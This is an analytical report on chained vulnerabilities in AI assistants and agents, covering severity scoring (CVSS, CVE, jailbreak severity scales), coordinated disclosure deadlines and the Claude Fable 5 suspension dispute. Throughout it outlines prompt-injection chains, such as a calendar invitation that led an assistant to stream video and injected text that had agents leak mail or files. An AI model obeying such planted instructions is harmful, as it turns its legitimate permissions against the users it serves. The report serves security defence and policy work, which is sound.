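By then, somebody else had stolen Cline's credentials. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the theft to January 27, almost two weeks before publication. Cline tried to cancel the stolen credentials on February 9 but deleted the wrong one. On February 17, someone used a credential that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) says the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, another AI agent.

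The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. The figure in the title of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) is the rough number of downloads, and the number of machines may be lower because one machine can download a program more than once. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline considered OpenClaw non-malicious and found no evidence that the incident had exposed users' data. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration better than a criminal campaign. If so, the researcher ran the demonstration on users who had not agreed to it, and could have used the same access to install malware.

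### The evidence for the promptware kill chain

Schneier and colleagues looked for a longer-term pattern in 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They call such attacks *promptware*, meaning prompts that behave like malicious software, and counted how many of the seven stages of their kill chain each attack went through. In one attack, a calendar invitation contained hidden instructions. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and secretly streamed video of the user. The researchers counted five stages in this attack, including persistence, because the invitation stayed in the calendar, and lateral movement, because the assistant opened another program.

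| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

Schneier and colleagues conclude that attacks have developed from simple tricks into campaigns with several steps. The averages calculated from their counts support this only in part. Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the set includes just three attacks from 2023. No attack in the set went through more than five stages. Only two gave the attacker continuing remote control through prompts alone, and only one involved exploring the system after entry to choose the next step.

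The paper also gives three different counts of the attacks that went through at least four stages: at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction, and 22 when its detailed counts are added up. The figure of 15 matches the count for the last period alone, which may be where it came from. The differences don't affect the overall pattern.

A more basic difficulty is that the number of stages in an attack can differ from the number of flaws it uses. Schneier and colleagues count a malicious email as persistent if it stays in a mailbox where the assistant may find it again, which requires no extra flaw. Conversely, the two Copilot flaws that let data out would both belong to the final stage, in which the attacker gets what he wanted. The number of stages is therefore a rough guide to how elaborate an attack is, but a poor guide to how many flaws it needed or how many repairs would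 stop it.

Most of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers. Many of these worked against products in public use, which makes them more convincing than attacks on laboratory models, but they don't show that anyone was harmed. The first real financial loss that the paper identifies happened in November 2024, when someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The attack had only three stages, and its tricks included posing as an administrator. It was part of a public challenge whose organisers had invited people to attempt this.

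In a shorter article, Schneier and colleagues compare promptware with Stuxnet and NotPetya, two of the most destructive pieces of malware ever released. The comparison reasonably describes how the attacks proceed, but none of the attacks in the set did damage on that scale. They show that long attacks on AI products are possible. There is much less evidence about whether criminals use long attacks, or need to when a short one works.

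### What the five cases share

Every chain relied heavily on ordinary software flaws or settings, as well as on the AI component. The researcher who found the Cline chain points out that each of its components was already well known. Varonis says that, of the three types of flaw in its chain, one is more than a decade old and another is well documented. The new element was a model that would act on a stranger's text, which let attackers reach old flaws that they previously couldn't. A company that has one team test the model and another test the software could easily miss such a chain, because each team would see only half of it.

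The assistants also carried out much of the attacks using permissions they had for good reasons. Copilot is supposed to search a user's mail, and Claude to remember earlier conversations. The approved services that carried the data out had legitimate uses too. Such chains are hard to spot because most of the steps look like normal use.

The attacks required little from the victim. The Copilot and Quarkslab chains each needed one click, and the Claude.ai chain needed a click and a press of Enter. In the Cline case, developers only had to install or update a program they already trusted. OpenAI does not say what a ChatGPT Agent user would have had to do.

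The cases differ most in how the companies handled them.

| Product | Time from report to fix | What the public learned, and when |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Within one business day | The outline and success rate, after the fix |
| Claude.ai | Unknown, with two flaws still open at publication | Full details, when the first flaw was fixed |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Unknown | A short record after the fix, and full details 11 days later |
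| Quarkslab's customer | Unknown | Full details in a mock system, with the customer unnamed |
| Cline | 39 days, and 8 more to cancel the last stolen credential | Full details, on the day of the main fix |

The time to a fix is known for only two of the five cases, and Cline's fix took almost 40 times as long as ChatGPT Agent's. OpenAI had invited the people testing ChatGPT Agent and was working with them, which favoured a fast fix. The report to Cline came from a stranger and went to an inbox that nobody seems to have been watching. Only the ChatGPT Agent case has a numerical success rate, which is too little evidence to say how reliable such chains usually are.

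### The chains that nobody publishes

These cases are public only because somebody chose to publish them, so they can't be taken as typical. Published cases differ systematically from unpublished ones, which statisticians call a *selection effect*.

Oasis, Varonis and Quarkslab all sell security services, and a dramatic chain with a memorable name is good advertising. They have less reason to publish a month of failed attempts, so published work probably makes chains look easier to build than they are. Companies that write about flaws in their own products have the opposite incentive. OpenAI chose to describe an attack that it had fixed within a day, and a company that took a year to fix one would be less eager to write about it.

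In its account of the ChatGPT Agent chain, OpenAI also mentions work by the UK AI Security Institute on safeguards against biological misuse. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws, which OpenAI summarises in a few sentences. Some concerned settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering the company's checks. The summary doesn't show how many of these flaws formed chains. The institute had help that real attackers would lack, including details of the safeguards' design and an exemption from account bans, so some of the flaws might have been very hard for anyone else to find.

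Fixes to cloud products can easily go unnoticed. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, and it says it published its record only for transparency, because customers had nothing to install. If neither Microsoft nor Varonis had disclosed the chain, the public would have had no sign that it existed.

Criminals have the strongest reason to keep a working chain secret. People discovered the misuse of Cline because it ended with an unauthorised release that anyone could download. A thief who used the Copilot chain would have left much less for others to notice. The victim would have seen Copilot working for a moment and perhaps an odd answer, and the link led to Microsoft. Microsoft says nobody exploited the flaw, and it is in the best position to know, but outsiders cannot check.

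Public databases do not solve the problem, because they depend on the same published reports and may mix different kinds of event. OECD's *Claude AI Vulnerabilities Enable Silent Data Theft and Malicious Redirects* (2026) lists the Oasis research in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, although Oasis describes a test and mentions no real victims. Counting entries in such a list would combine demonstrations with actual attacks. The count could rise because attackers had become more active, but it would also rise if more researchers looked for chains or if companies released more assistants with access to private data. Any of these changes could also explain the increase in Schneier and colleagues' set from 3 attacks in 2023 to 21 in 2025 and January 2026.

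## How is the severity of a chain judged?

Most organisations know of more flaws than they can fix at once, so they rank them and start with the worst. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and anything above that as critical. FIRST, a non-profit that supports security response teams, owns CVSS and designed it to rate flaws individually, as its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains. FIRST offers separate guidance for chains.

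### Why separate scores miss the chain

A CVSS score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do. To rate ease of exploitation, an analyst records whether the attacker can work over the internet, needs an account, or depends on a user doing something. To rate damage, the analyst records whether the flaw exposes data, alters it, or stops the system from working.

The analyst should count only damage that she is confident the attacker can do. One of FIRST's examples is a web server that reveals the administrator's password to a stranger. The analyst scores the loss of the password, but not what an administrator could do with it, because she has no evidence that the stranger can reach a login page. This rule is sensible for a single flaw, but if a second flaw exposes the login page, neither flaw's score will include what an attacker could do by logging in as the administrator.

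Older CVSS documentation told analysts to ignore interactions between flaws. LevelBlue's *CVSS for Penetration Test Results (Part II)* objects to this, using the example of a network with two weaknesses. The network uses Telnet, an old remote-login program that sends passwords unencrypted, and it lets an attacker on the network redirect other people's traffic through his own machine. Together, these weaknesses let the attacker collect the passwords.

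Attackers do use low-scoring flaws. Tenable's *Daisy Chaining* describes a 2019 FBI notice listing a dozen flaws that a Chinese hacking group, APT10, had used against governments and cloud providers. The list included low- and medium-severity flaws, mostly ones that leak information. Tenable has a commercial interest in this point because it sells tools for finding flaws, but a firm that fixed only high- and critical-severity flaws would have left the lower-severity ones open.

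### Scoring the whole chain

FIRST's guidance on chains is optional. An analyst who scores a chain should list each flaw with its own score, then give a score for the combination. The combined score is based on the least restrictive conditions for exploiting the flaws and the most serious damage.

The example below adapts FIRST's own, with a milder second flaw. The scores come from the CVSS 4.0 formula.

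| | Who can exploit it | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flaw | Anyone on the internet, once a user does something ordinary, such as opening a page | Lets the attacker run code, with limited effects | 5.3 (medium) |
| Second flaw | Someone who can already run code on the machine as an ordinary user | Exposes all the confidential data | 6.8 (medium) |
| Chain | Anyone on the internet, once a user does something ordinary | Exposes all the confidential data | 7.1 (high) |

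Suppose two flaws are each rated medium, and the first gives an attacker the access needed to exploit the second. A firm that fixes high-severity flaws within a month and medium ones when it has time will put off both repairs unless somebody scores the chain as a whole.

CVSS scores are closer to rankings than to measurements, so the size of the increase from 6.8 to 7.1 says little about how much more severe the chain is. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, asked experts which groups were worse, and ranked the groups with a method used for chess players. It then spread the ranking over the available scores. Adding or averaging the scores of two links would therefore be meaningless. Even the boundary between medium and high is the average of where five committee members drew it.

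FIRST's rule for chains can also mislead an analyst who applies it to each condition separately. In the table, the first flaw needs a user's action but no account, while the second needs an account but no action. Choosing the easier option for each condition would describe an attack that needs neither, which this attacker cannot carry out. FIRST avoids this mistake in its own example by taking all the entry conditions from the first flaw. The second flaw in that example gives full control of the machine and scores 8.5 alone. The chain scores 8.7, but choosing the easier option for each condition would raise that to 9.3 and make it critical. It is safer to score the whole path, using what the attacker needs at the start and the damage at the end.

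Even a correct CVSS score omits some information that matters for severity. It can record that an attack depends on special conditions, but not the attack's success rate, such as the 50% for the ChatGPT Agent chain.

### One number per flaw

The CVE catalogue of known flaws also treats the links in a chain separately. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on August 25, 2026, instruct the organisations that assign numbers to give different numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently. Many of these organisations make the affected products. If one programming error can occur only when another does, the two count as a single flaw.

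The vulnerabilities in a chain can usually be fixed separately, so each should get its own vulnerability ID, and the chain itself gets none. Whoever assigns the IDs should explain how they are related when they judge it useful or necessary, so someone who looks up one vulnerability may find no mention of the others.

Several flaws can also share one catalogue number. Microsoft's record for the Copilot chain has one number, although Varonis described three flaws. Under the current rules, which are newer than that record, assigners should use one number if they are unsure whether flaws can be fixed independently. Microsoft may have had a good reason for using one, but the number of catalogue entries is a poor guide to the number of links in a chain.

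A chain of jailbreak techniques will often have no CVE number. The CVE Program does not normally count getting past an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability, and the filters around a language model seem to fit that description. There are exceptions, for example if the method is fundamentally ineffective, and an organization that assigns CVE numbers is not allowed to reject a flaw just because the product uses AI. A chain that everyone involved intends to keep secret will not have a number either, because the rules reserve numbers for flaws that somebody has disclosed or will disclose.

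### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which is meant to fill part of this gap. It covers jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

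An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. The table combines the July draft with the earlier outline in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target and task |
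| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the four scores to get an initial level, which they can then raise but not lower. They might raise it because the jailbreak links with other open findings to create a materially worse combined risk, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to need its own response, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

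Anthropic therefore explicitly addresses chains, but relies on the assessor's judgment, whereas FIRST has a rule. The breadth axis also helps a little, because a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack.

Under the draft, however, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 and scored no further. Many links would score zero by themselves. A technique that gets a request past the input filter gains the attacker nothing if the model then refuses, just as the office assistant's file-access flaw cost $0 on its own. The draft does not make clear whether an assessor can still raise the rating because another technique overcomes the refusal. If she can't, the scale will miss chains whose links look harmless individually.

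Someone judging the severity of a chain also has to know about the other findings. A researcher who reports one jailbreak usually can't see what other people have reported, so only the developer is likely to notice that two reported findings can be combined into a chain.

### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do without the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 that let outsiders run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw was in Log4j, a logging tool built into many programs.

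In two of the hypothetical CJS examples, somebody jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model can, which would have been serious. In a third, somebody gets a present-day model to do the same thing. That finding is rated CJS-0 because the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero.

This is a reasonable way to measure uplift, but a CJS level then needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. It also makes one company's rating depend on other companies' safeguards. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak protections, a jailbreak of the first model adds less to what attackers can already do. The jailbreak's severity rating falls, even though nobody has fixed anything and attackers have more options.

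Discoverability can change even faster. If a researcher finds a difficult jailbreak and tells only the developer, it scores zero on that axis. If she publishes it the next day, it gets the full score, and the higher total may raise its severity level even though the technique is the same.

Counting discoverability toward severity makes sense because more people can use a published jailbreak. But a low discoverability score holds only until someone else finds the technique. The draft gives a full score to techniques so easy to find that they are effectively public, and zero to techniques that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. An easily found jailbreak that one researcher has reported privately fits both descriptions. Scoring it zero would wrongly assume that attackers don't know about it just because the researcher hasn't published it.

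A single CJS level does not show whether a jailbreak is dangerous in itself or has merely become well known. CVSS handles this better by rating the two separately. Its base score describes the flaw and does not change when the flaw is made public, while a separate set of ratings covers what is known about actual exploitation. FIRST asks people to label scores so that readers can see which ratings went into them.

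### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic drew up its scale after a dispute about the severity of one jailbreak took two of its models offline. Public accounts do not describe that jailbreak as a chain, but the dispute shows that models can go offline when a developer and a government have no agreed way to judge a finding.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

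Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specifics about its security concern. Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026) cites reports that officials feared a jailbreak could let adversaries use the models to discover vulnerabilities. It adds that if Fable 5 is easy to jailbreak, it makes sense to restrict it in the same way as Mythos 5. This is probably the best argument for the order, since the two models differ mainly in their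 safeguards.

Anthropic replied the same day that the jailbreak was narrow. The government had given the company only verbal evidence of the technique, which essentially had the model read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said a demonstration had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would stop every leading developer from releasing new ones.

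According to Anthropic's account of June 30, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

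The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that it did so after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Later that month, FAR.AI tested it and found no universal jailbreak, but that result does not show how serious the Amazon technique had been.

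### Why outsiders could not settle the dispute

The two sides may have been answering different questions. Anthropic showed that other models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, which suggests that those results gave attackers little or nothing new. The finding would then probably be CJS-0 on the scale Anthropic later proposed. An official might worry more about what the same technique could find in other code, where a stronger model might do better than the eight Anthropic tested. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report.

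Outsiders could not check either position because Anthropic did not name the vulnerabilities or publish its full test results, and the government did not explain its reasoning in the letter. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but this is a secondhand account and concerns the safeguards as a whole. CAISI was also not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

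Accounts differ even on the basic facts. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says officials had heard of jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies, and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's statement says the company understood that the government had seen one potential jailbreak, and does not mention an earlier request to act. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admits knowing very little about the specifics.

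The missing details are the kind people withhold to avoid helping attackers. If Anthropic was right, that reason was weak here, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new and that a classifier now blocks should be fairly safe to publish. If the government was right, publishing the details could have been dangerous, but withholding them meant the public had to take the government's judgment on trust.

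### Can developers grade their own flaws?

Makers of ordinary software often score their own flaws too, but other people can check the scores. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the ratings behind it. Anyone can dispute a CVE entry, and if a maker refuses to assign a CVE number to a publicly known flaw, or fails to respond within 72 hours, another body in the CVE programme decides whether it is a vulnerability. The CJS draft has no comparable process for appeals or outside grading.

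A developer has reasons to prefer a low severity grade, since a high one may require an emergency response, alarm customers or, after June 2026, lead a government to intervene. But it also has reason to grade honestly, because it will look much worse if it dismisses a serious jailbreak and somebody then uses it.

The floor offers some protection, because a developer cannot use its discretion to lower the initial level. But the developer can still influence the scores that produce that level, for example by deciding which rival tools to compare with or which reporters to trust. It can also choose not to raise the level when two findings form a chain, and nobody outside would notice, since only the developer knows about both.

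It therefore makes sense to let developers raise a grade, but not to make them the only judges of severity. An outside assessor could examine the techniques and the list of open findings in confidence, then publish the grade and the reasons for it without revealing how to reproduce the chain. If the developer and the government disagreed, as they did over Fable 5, the assessor would have to be independent of both.

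So far, developers are also writing the scales. Anthropic drafted its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has since released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. These developers know the technology best, but they also sell the models that the scales would be used to grade.

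The Forum's framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four axes, which are similar to Anthropic's. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the first two axes measure severity, the other two measure likelihood, and a final rating combines them. Scoring severity and likelihood separately makes it easier to see whether a jailbreak is dangerous or just easy to obtain. But capability gain also limits the other scores, so a link that gives attackers nothing by itself could again be rated too low. The Forum says a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and advises against relying on version 1.0 while it collects comments until December 21.

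## What do disclosure rules require when the finding is a chain?

Disclosure rules cover whom the finder of a flaw should tell, how long she should wait and what she may publish. Most come from ordinary software security and, like severity scores, deal with one flaw at a time. Someone who finds a chain has to apply them to several flaws at once, often with several companies involved.

### From private report to public advisory

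Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report to the *vendor*, the company or project that makes the product. The vendor's staff triage the report by reproducing the flaw, judging how serious it is and deciding how soon to deal with it. They then write and test a fix while everyone involved observes the embargo. Finally, the vendor or the finder publishes an *advisory*, a notice that describes the flaw and tells users how to get the fix.

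A finder who gets no answer, or who can't tell which vendor is responsible, can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It has taken reports and arranged fixes among vendors since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026).

If CERT/CC decides to take on a case, it contacts the vendor and plans to publish a notice, usually 45 days after its first attempt at contact. In the meantime, it helps the vendor test a patch and warn *downstream* vendors, whose own products contain the affected software. If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors itself, sends a reminder and publishes anyway. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the vendor and the finder usually see a draft one or two weeks before publication, but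 CERT/CC decides what appears on its site.

The 45-day limit dates from 2000, when *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000) reported that CERT would publish vulnerabilities whether or not a patch was ready. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets this limit, with exceptions for flaws that attackers are already using, threats that are especially serious or trivial, and fixes that require changing an established standard.

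Disclosure deadlines exist because vendors were slow without them. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade (Google Project Zero, 2019, updated July 2025). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under a 90-day deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% of the team's reports in time, and only 95 of 2,131 flaws became public without a patch.

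### Project Zero's shrinking deadline

Disclosure after 90 days became a convention well beyond Google, but Project Zero has changed the deadline's terms several times. The table combines Willis (2021) with Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

| Terms from | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Day 90, whether or not a fix exists |
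| 2021 | 30 days after the fix, if the vendor fixes the flaw within 90 days; otherwise day 90 |
| November 2026 | Day 90, whether or not a fix exists |
| February 2, 2027 | Day 60, on the same terms |
| January 3, 2028 | Day 30, on the same terms |

The November 2026 change also removed a 14-day grace period for vendors who had nearly finished a patch. Project Zero attributes the change to language models, which help attackers find flaws and work out from a patch which flaw it fixes. The models have also increased the team's own findings from a few a year to several a week in some products, so the team no longer has time to negotiate each disclosure date.

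Vendors had warned against a sudden switch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* lists their objections: attackers could learn of unfixed flaws, companies might fix Project Zero's findings before more severe flaws, and some companies might stop trying. The slower schedule only postpones the first problem.

Anthropic shortened its deadlines in the same month. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the company now allows 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, instead of 90. These limits apply to flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software. A separate Anthropic policy covers outsiders' reports about its own products.

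When deadlines depend on severity, two medium-severity links in a chain would get 45 days instead of 30 unless someone scored the chain as a whole. Project Zero avoids this problem by giving every flaw the same deadline. It reasons that severity affects how much harm a flaw does, but not how likely attackers are to find it.

Shorter deadlines don't by themselves produce faster repairs. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about one in eight. Some of the reports were presumably recent, and maintainers may have patched flaws without telling Anthropic. Even so, anyone who reports a chain to a volunteer project will probably wait a long time for a fix.

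### When one link is fixed and others are not

A vendor could call a chain fixed after repairing one link, and the finder could disagree because the other flaws remain. This happened with the Claude.ai chain, which Oasis published in full when Anthropic had repaired one of its three flaws.

Even a single vendor rarely fixes every reported flaw on the same day. Google Project Zero's public list of reports includes 14 flaws in image-handling software that it reported to Apple on August 25, 2026. Apple fixed two after 20 days and two after 62 days, and the other ten were still open on November 3. The list doesn't show whether any of these flaws formed a chain. If some did, Apple's customers could have spent weeks with only part of the chain fixed.

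The 2021 terms could spread the publication of a chain over more than a month. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw that a vendor fixes on day 47, whose details appear on day 77, and another fixed on day 83, whose details appear on day 113. If these were two links in one chain, reported on the same day, readers would have had 36 days to study the first before the second came out. Under the current terms, both would become public on day 90. This is simpler, but a complete chain can now be published at once, before any of its flaws are fixed.

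Project Zero's defence of hard deadlines works less well for a complete chain. The team argues that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers little, because it typically publishes only one part of a chain and attackers would have to do substantial work to complete it. It acknowledges that attackers may quickly reuse a "full chain" exploit. The team made this argument before the November change, but the new terms don't allow a longer deadline for complete chains.

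A finder could meet the deadline by publishing only the repaired flaw, so that users know why to install the update, and leaving out how it connects to the others. This is reasonable when the other flaws are useless without the repaired one, but riskier when an attacker could replace it with something else, as with the Claude.ai chain.

### A chain with three vendors

Suppose three companies are each responsible for one of the office assistant's three flaws. The assistant's maker gave it access to every private file, its mail supplier lets it send data out without asking, and the company that trained the model hasn't stopped it from following instructions in incoming mail. The finder can't tell from the outside which company's code causes which flaw, so she contacts the assistant's maker first. Suppose also that she gives each company 90 days from the day she contacts it and publishes at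 the deadline, whether or not a fix exists.

| Day | What happens | Who needs to be told | What the finder could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She reports the attack | The assistant's maker | That she has reported a flaw |
| 10 | The assistant's maker traces the sending flaw to its supplier | The mail company | That she has reported a second flaw |
| 20 | The assistant's maker traces the first step to the model | The model company | That she has reported a third flaw |
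| 40 | The mail company adds a confirmation request | Other products that use its software | That an update is available |
| 85 | The assistant's maker restricts file access | Its customers, if they must install the change | That an update is available |
| 90 | The first deadline expires | The public | Details of the file-access flaw |
| 100 | The second deadline expires | The public | Details of the sending flaw |
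| 110 | The third deadline expires, and the retrained model still follows one hidden instruction in five | Other products that use the model, before this date | Details of the model's flaw, and so the whole chain |

By day 90, the original attack no longer works on this assistant. The people most at risk are customers of other assistants that use the same model and also have too much file access. Much the same attack could work on those assistants, and their suppliers may not have heard of it. Of the three parties, only the model company knows who all these suppliers are, so its warnings to them are more urgent than anything the finder publishes about the repaired flaws.

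Separate deadlines also reveal the chain gradually. A reader who learns on day 90 that the assistant could open any file, and on day 100 that it could send data out, then needs only a way to give it instructions, and prompt injection is an obvious candidate. The finder could choose one date for all three, but day 90 would give the model company only 70 days, and day 110 would keep the details from other users of the mail software for 70 days after the repair.

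Even announcing that reports exist can reveal information about a chain. Since July 2025, Project Zero has been testing a policy of publicly naming the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of each report. Willis (2025) hopes this will alert downstream vendors and says it reveals no technical details. That seems right for a single flaw, but three notices about products that customers use together would be a stronger hint that the flaws form a chain.

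Under CERT/CC's guidance, the coordinator contacts the vendors and helps warn companies downstream. It tells the affected vendors when it plans to publish and negotiates another date if necessary. If it isn't clear which vendor should assign a CVE number, CERT/CC can assign one itself to avoid a delay. The finder then deals with one organisation instead of three, and the coordinator, rather than a vendor, manages the publication schedule.

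In the invented case, only one of the three repairs would be finished when CERT/CC's default 45 days ran out. CERT/CC may publish earlier or later if a threat is especially serious, but its policy doesn't say which to do for a serious chain. Publishing early would help customers who can switch off the assistant's access to mail, while a delay would help those who depend on the unfinished repairs.

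Whoever reports the chain also has to judge how much of it each company should see. The mail company needs to know that a stranger can control what the assistant sends, because otherwise it may reasonably give its own flaw a low priority. It probably doesn't need the wording of the stranger's email, but the model company does, to test whether its retraining worked.

Organisations disagree about whether to inform anyone besides the vendor that will write the fix. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations, and asks vendors not to share them unnecessarily. In its experience, sharing under embargo leads to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It has rarely extended its deadlines, but it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from more than one manufacturer.

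### When a jailbreak works on competitors' models

In the three-vendor case, each company has something different to fix. A combination of jailbreak techniques may instead work against several developers' models, and each developer must then fix its own version of the same weakness. The first to finish has no technical reason to tell the others, which are its competitors. If it lets the finder publish as soon as its own model resists the combination, attackers can use the combination against the models that are still vulnerable.

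The finder should therefore tell all the affected developers at about the same time. To identify them, she has to try the combination on each model, which may break the companies' rules on use. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, both find jailbreaks professionally. They warn that legal protection for researchers may not cover this kind of testing.

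Developers also offer very different ways to report a jailbreak. The table follows Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account from August 2026.

| Channel | Who can use it | Terms for the finder |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Applicants whom the company accepts and who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | No disclosure without consent; unclear whether she may tell other developers |
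| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA | No payment; she may publish once she has agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers |
| Google's feedback tools inside its products | Any user | No place to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No stated terms; one serious report got only an automatic reply |

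According to this account, the NDAs have no end date. Anthropic's covers jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", so a finder may have to stay silent after the repair, whereas an embargo normally ends after a few months. When a chain works on several models, the more urgent problem is that a finder who has signed one company's NDA may not know whether they can warn other developers without legal risk.

The company itself may have more freedom. One published version of Anthropic's bounty terms allows, but does not require, the company to share the details of a report with third parties to get a flaw fixed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

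Anthropic's cyber programme handles these cases much better because it explicitly lets the finder warn everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company opened it because of outside pressure after the government's order against Fable 5, rather than because cyber jailbreaks are worse than biological ones. The timing supports them, though a company might also have better reasons for caution about weapons that could kill many people. Anthropic has also loosened the terms of Project Glasswing, whose partners use its Mythos model to search for software flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that partners may now share their findings outside the programme, which the earlier rules did not allow.

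In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic invites jailbreak reports at a separate email address and asks for enough detail to reproduce them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they say that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. But an address is not enough without a process for handling the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and he says he never heard from a person.

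Google, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for security flaws. Google says this is because such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic developed a classifier against the Amazon technique in only weeks, which partly supports their argument. Google may be right that a complete solution will take years, but that is a reason to expect repeated reports and doesn't explain why Google has no suitable place to receive them.

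Google's exclusion is only partial, however. Longpre and colleagues note that the company's security programme accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack, while reports of harmful content go elsewhere. A chain can involve both kinds of report. If a jailbreak is the first link in a theft of customer data, the security team would want to know about the theft, but the jailbreak alone might belong to another team. A finder who splits the report to fit the forms could make each link look harmless, as two links in the ChatGPT Agent chain did at first.

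### Proposals for shared reporting

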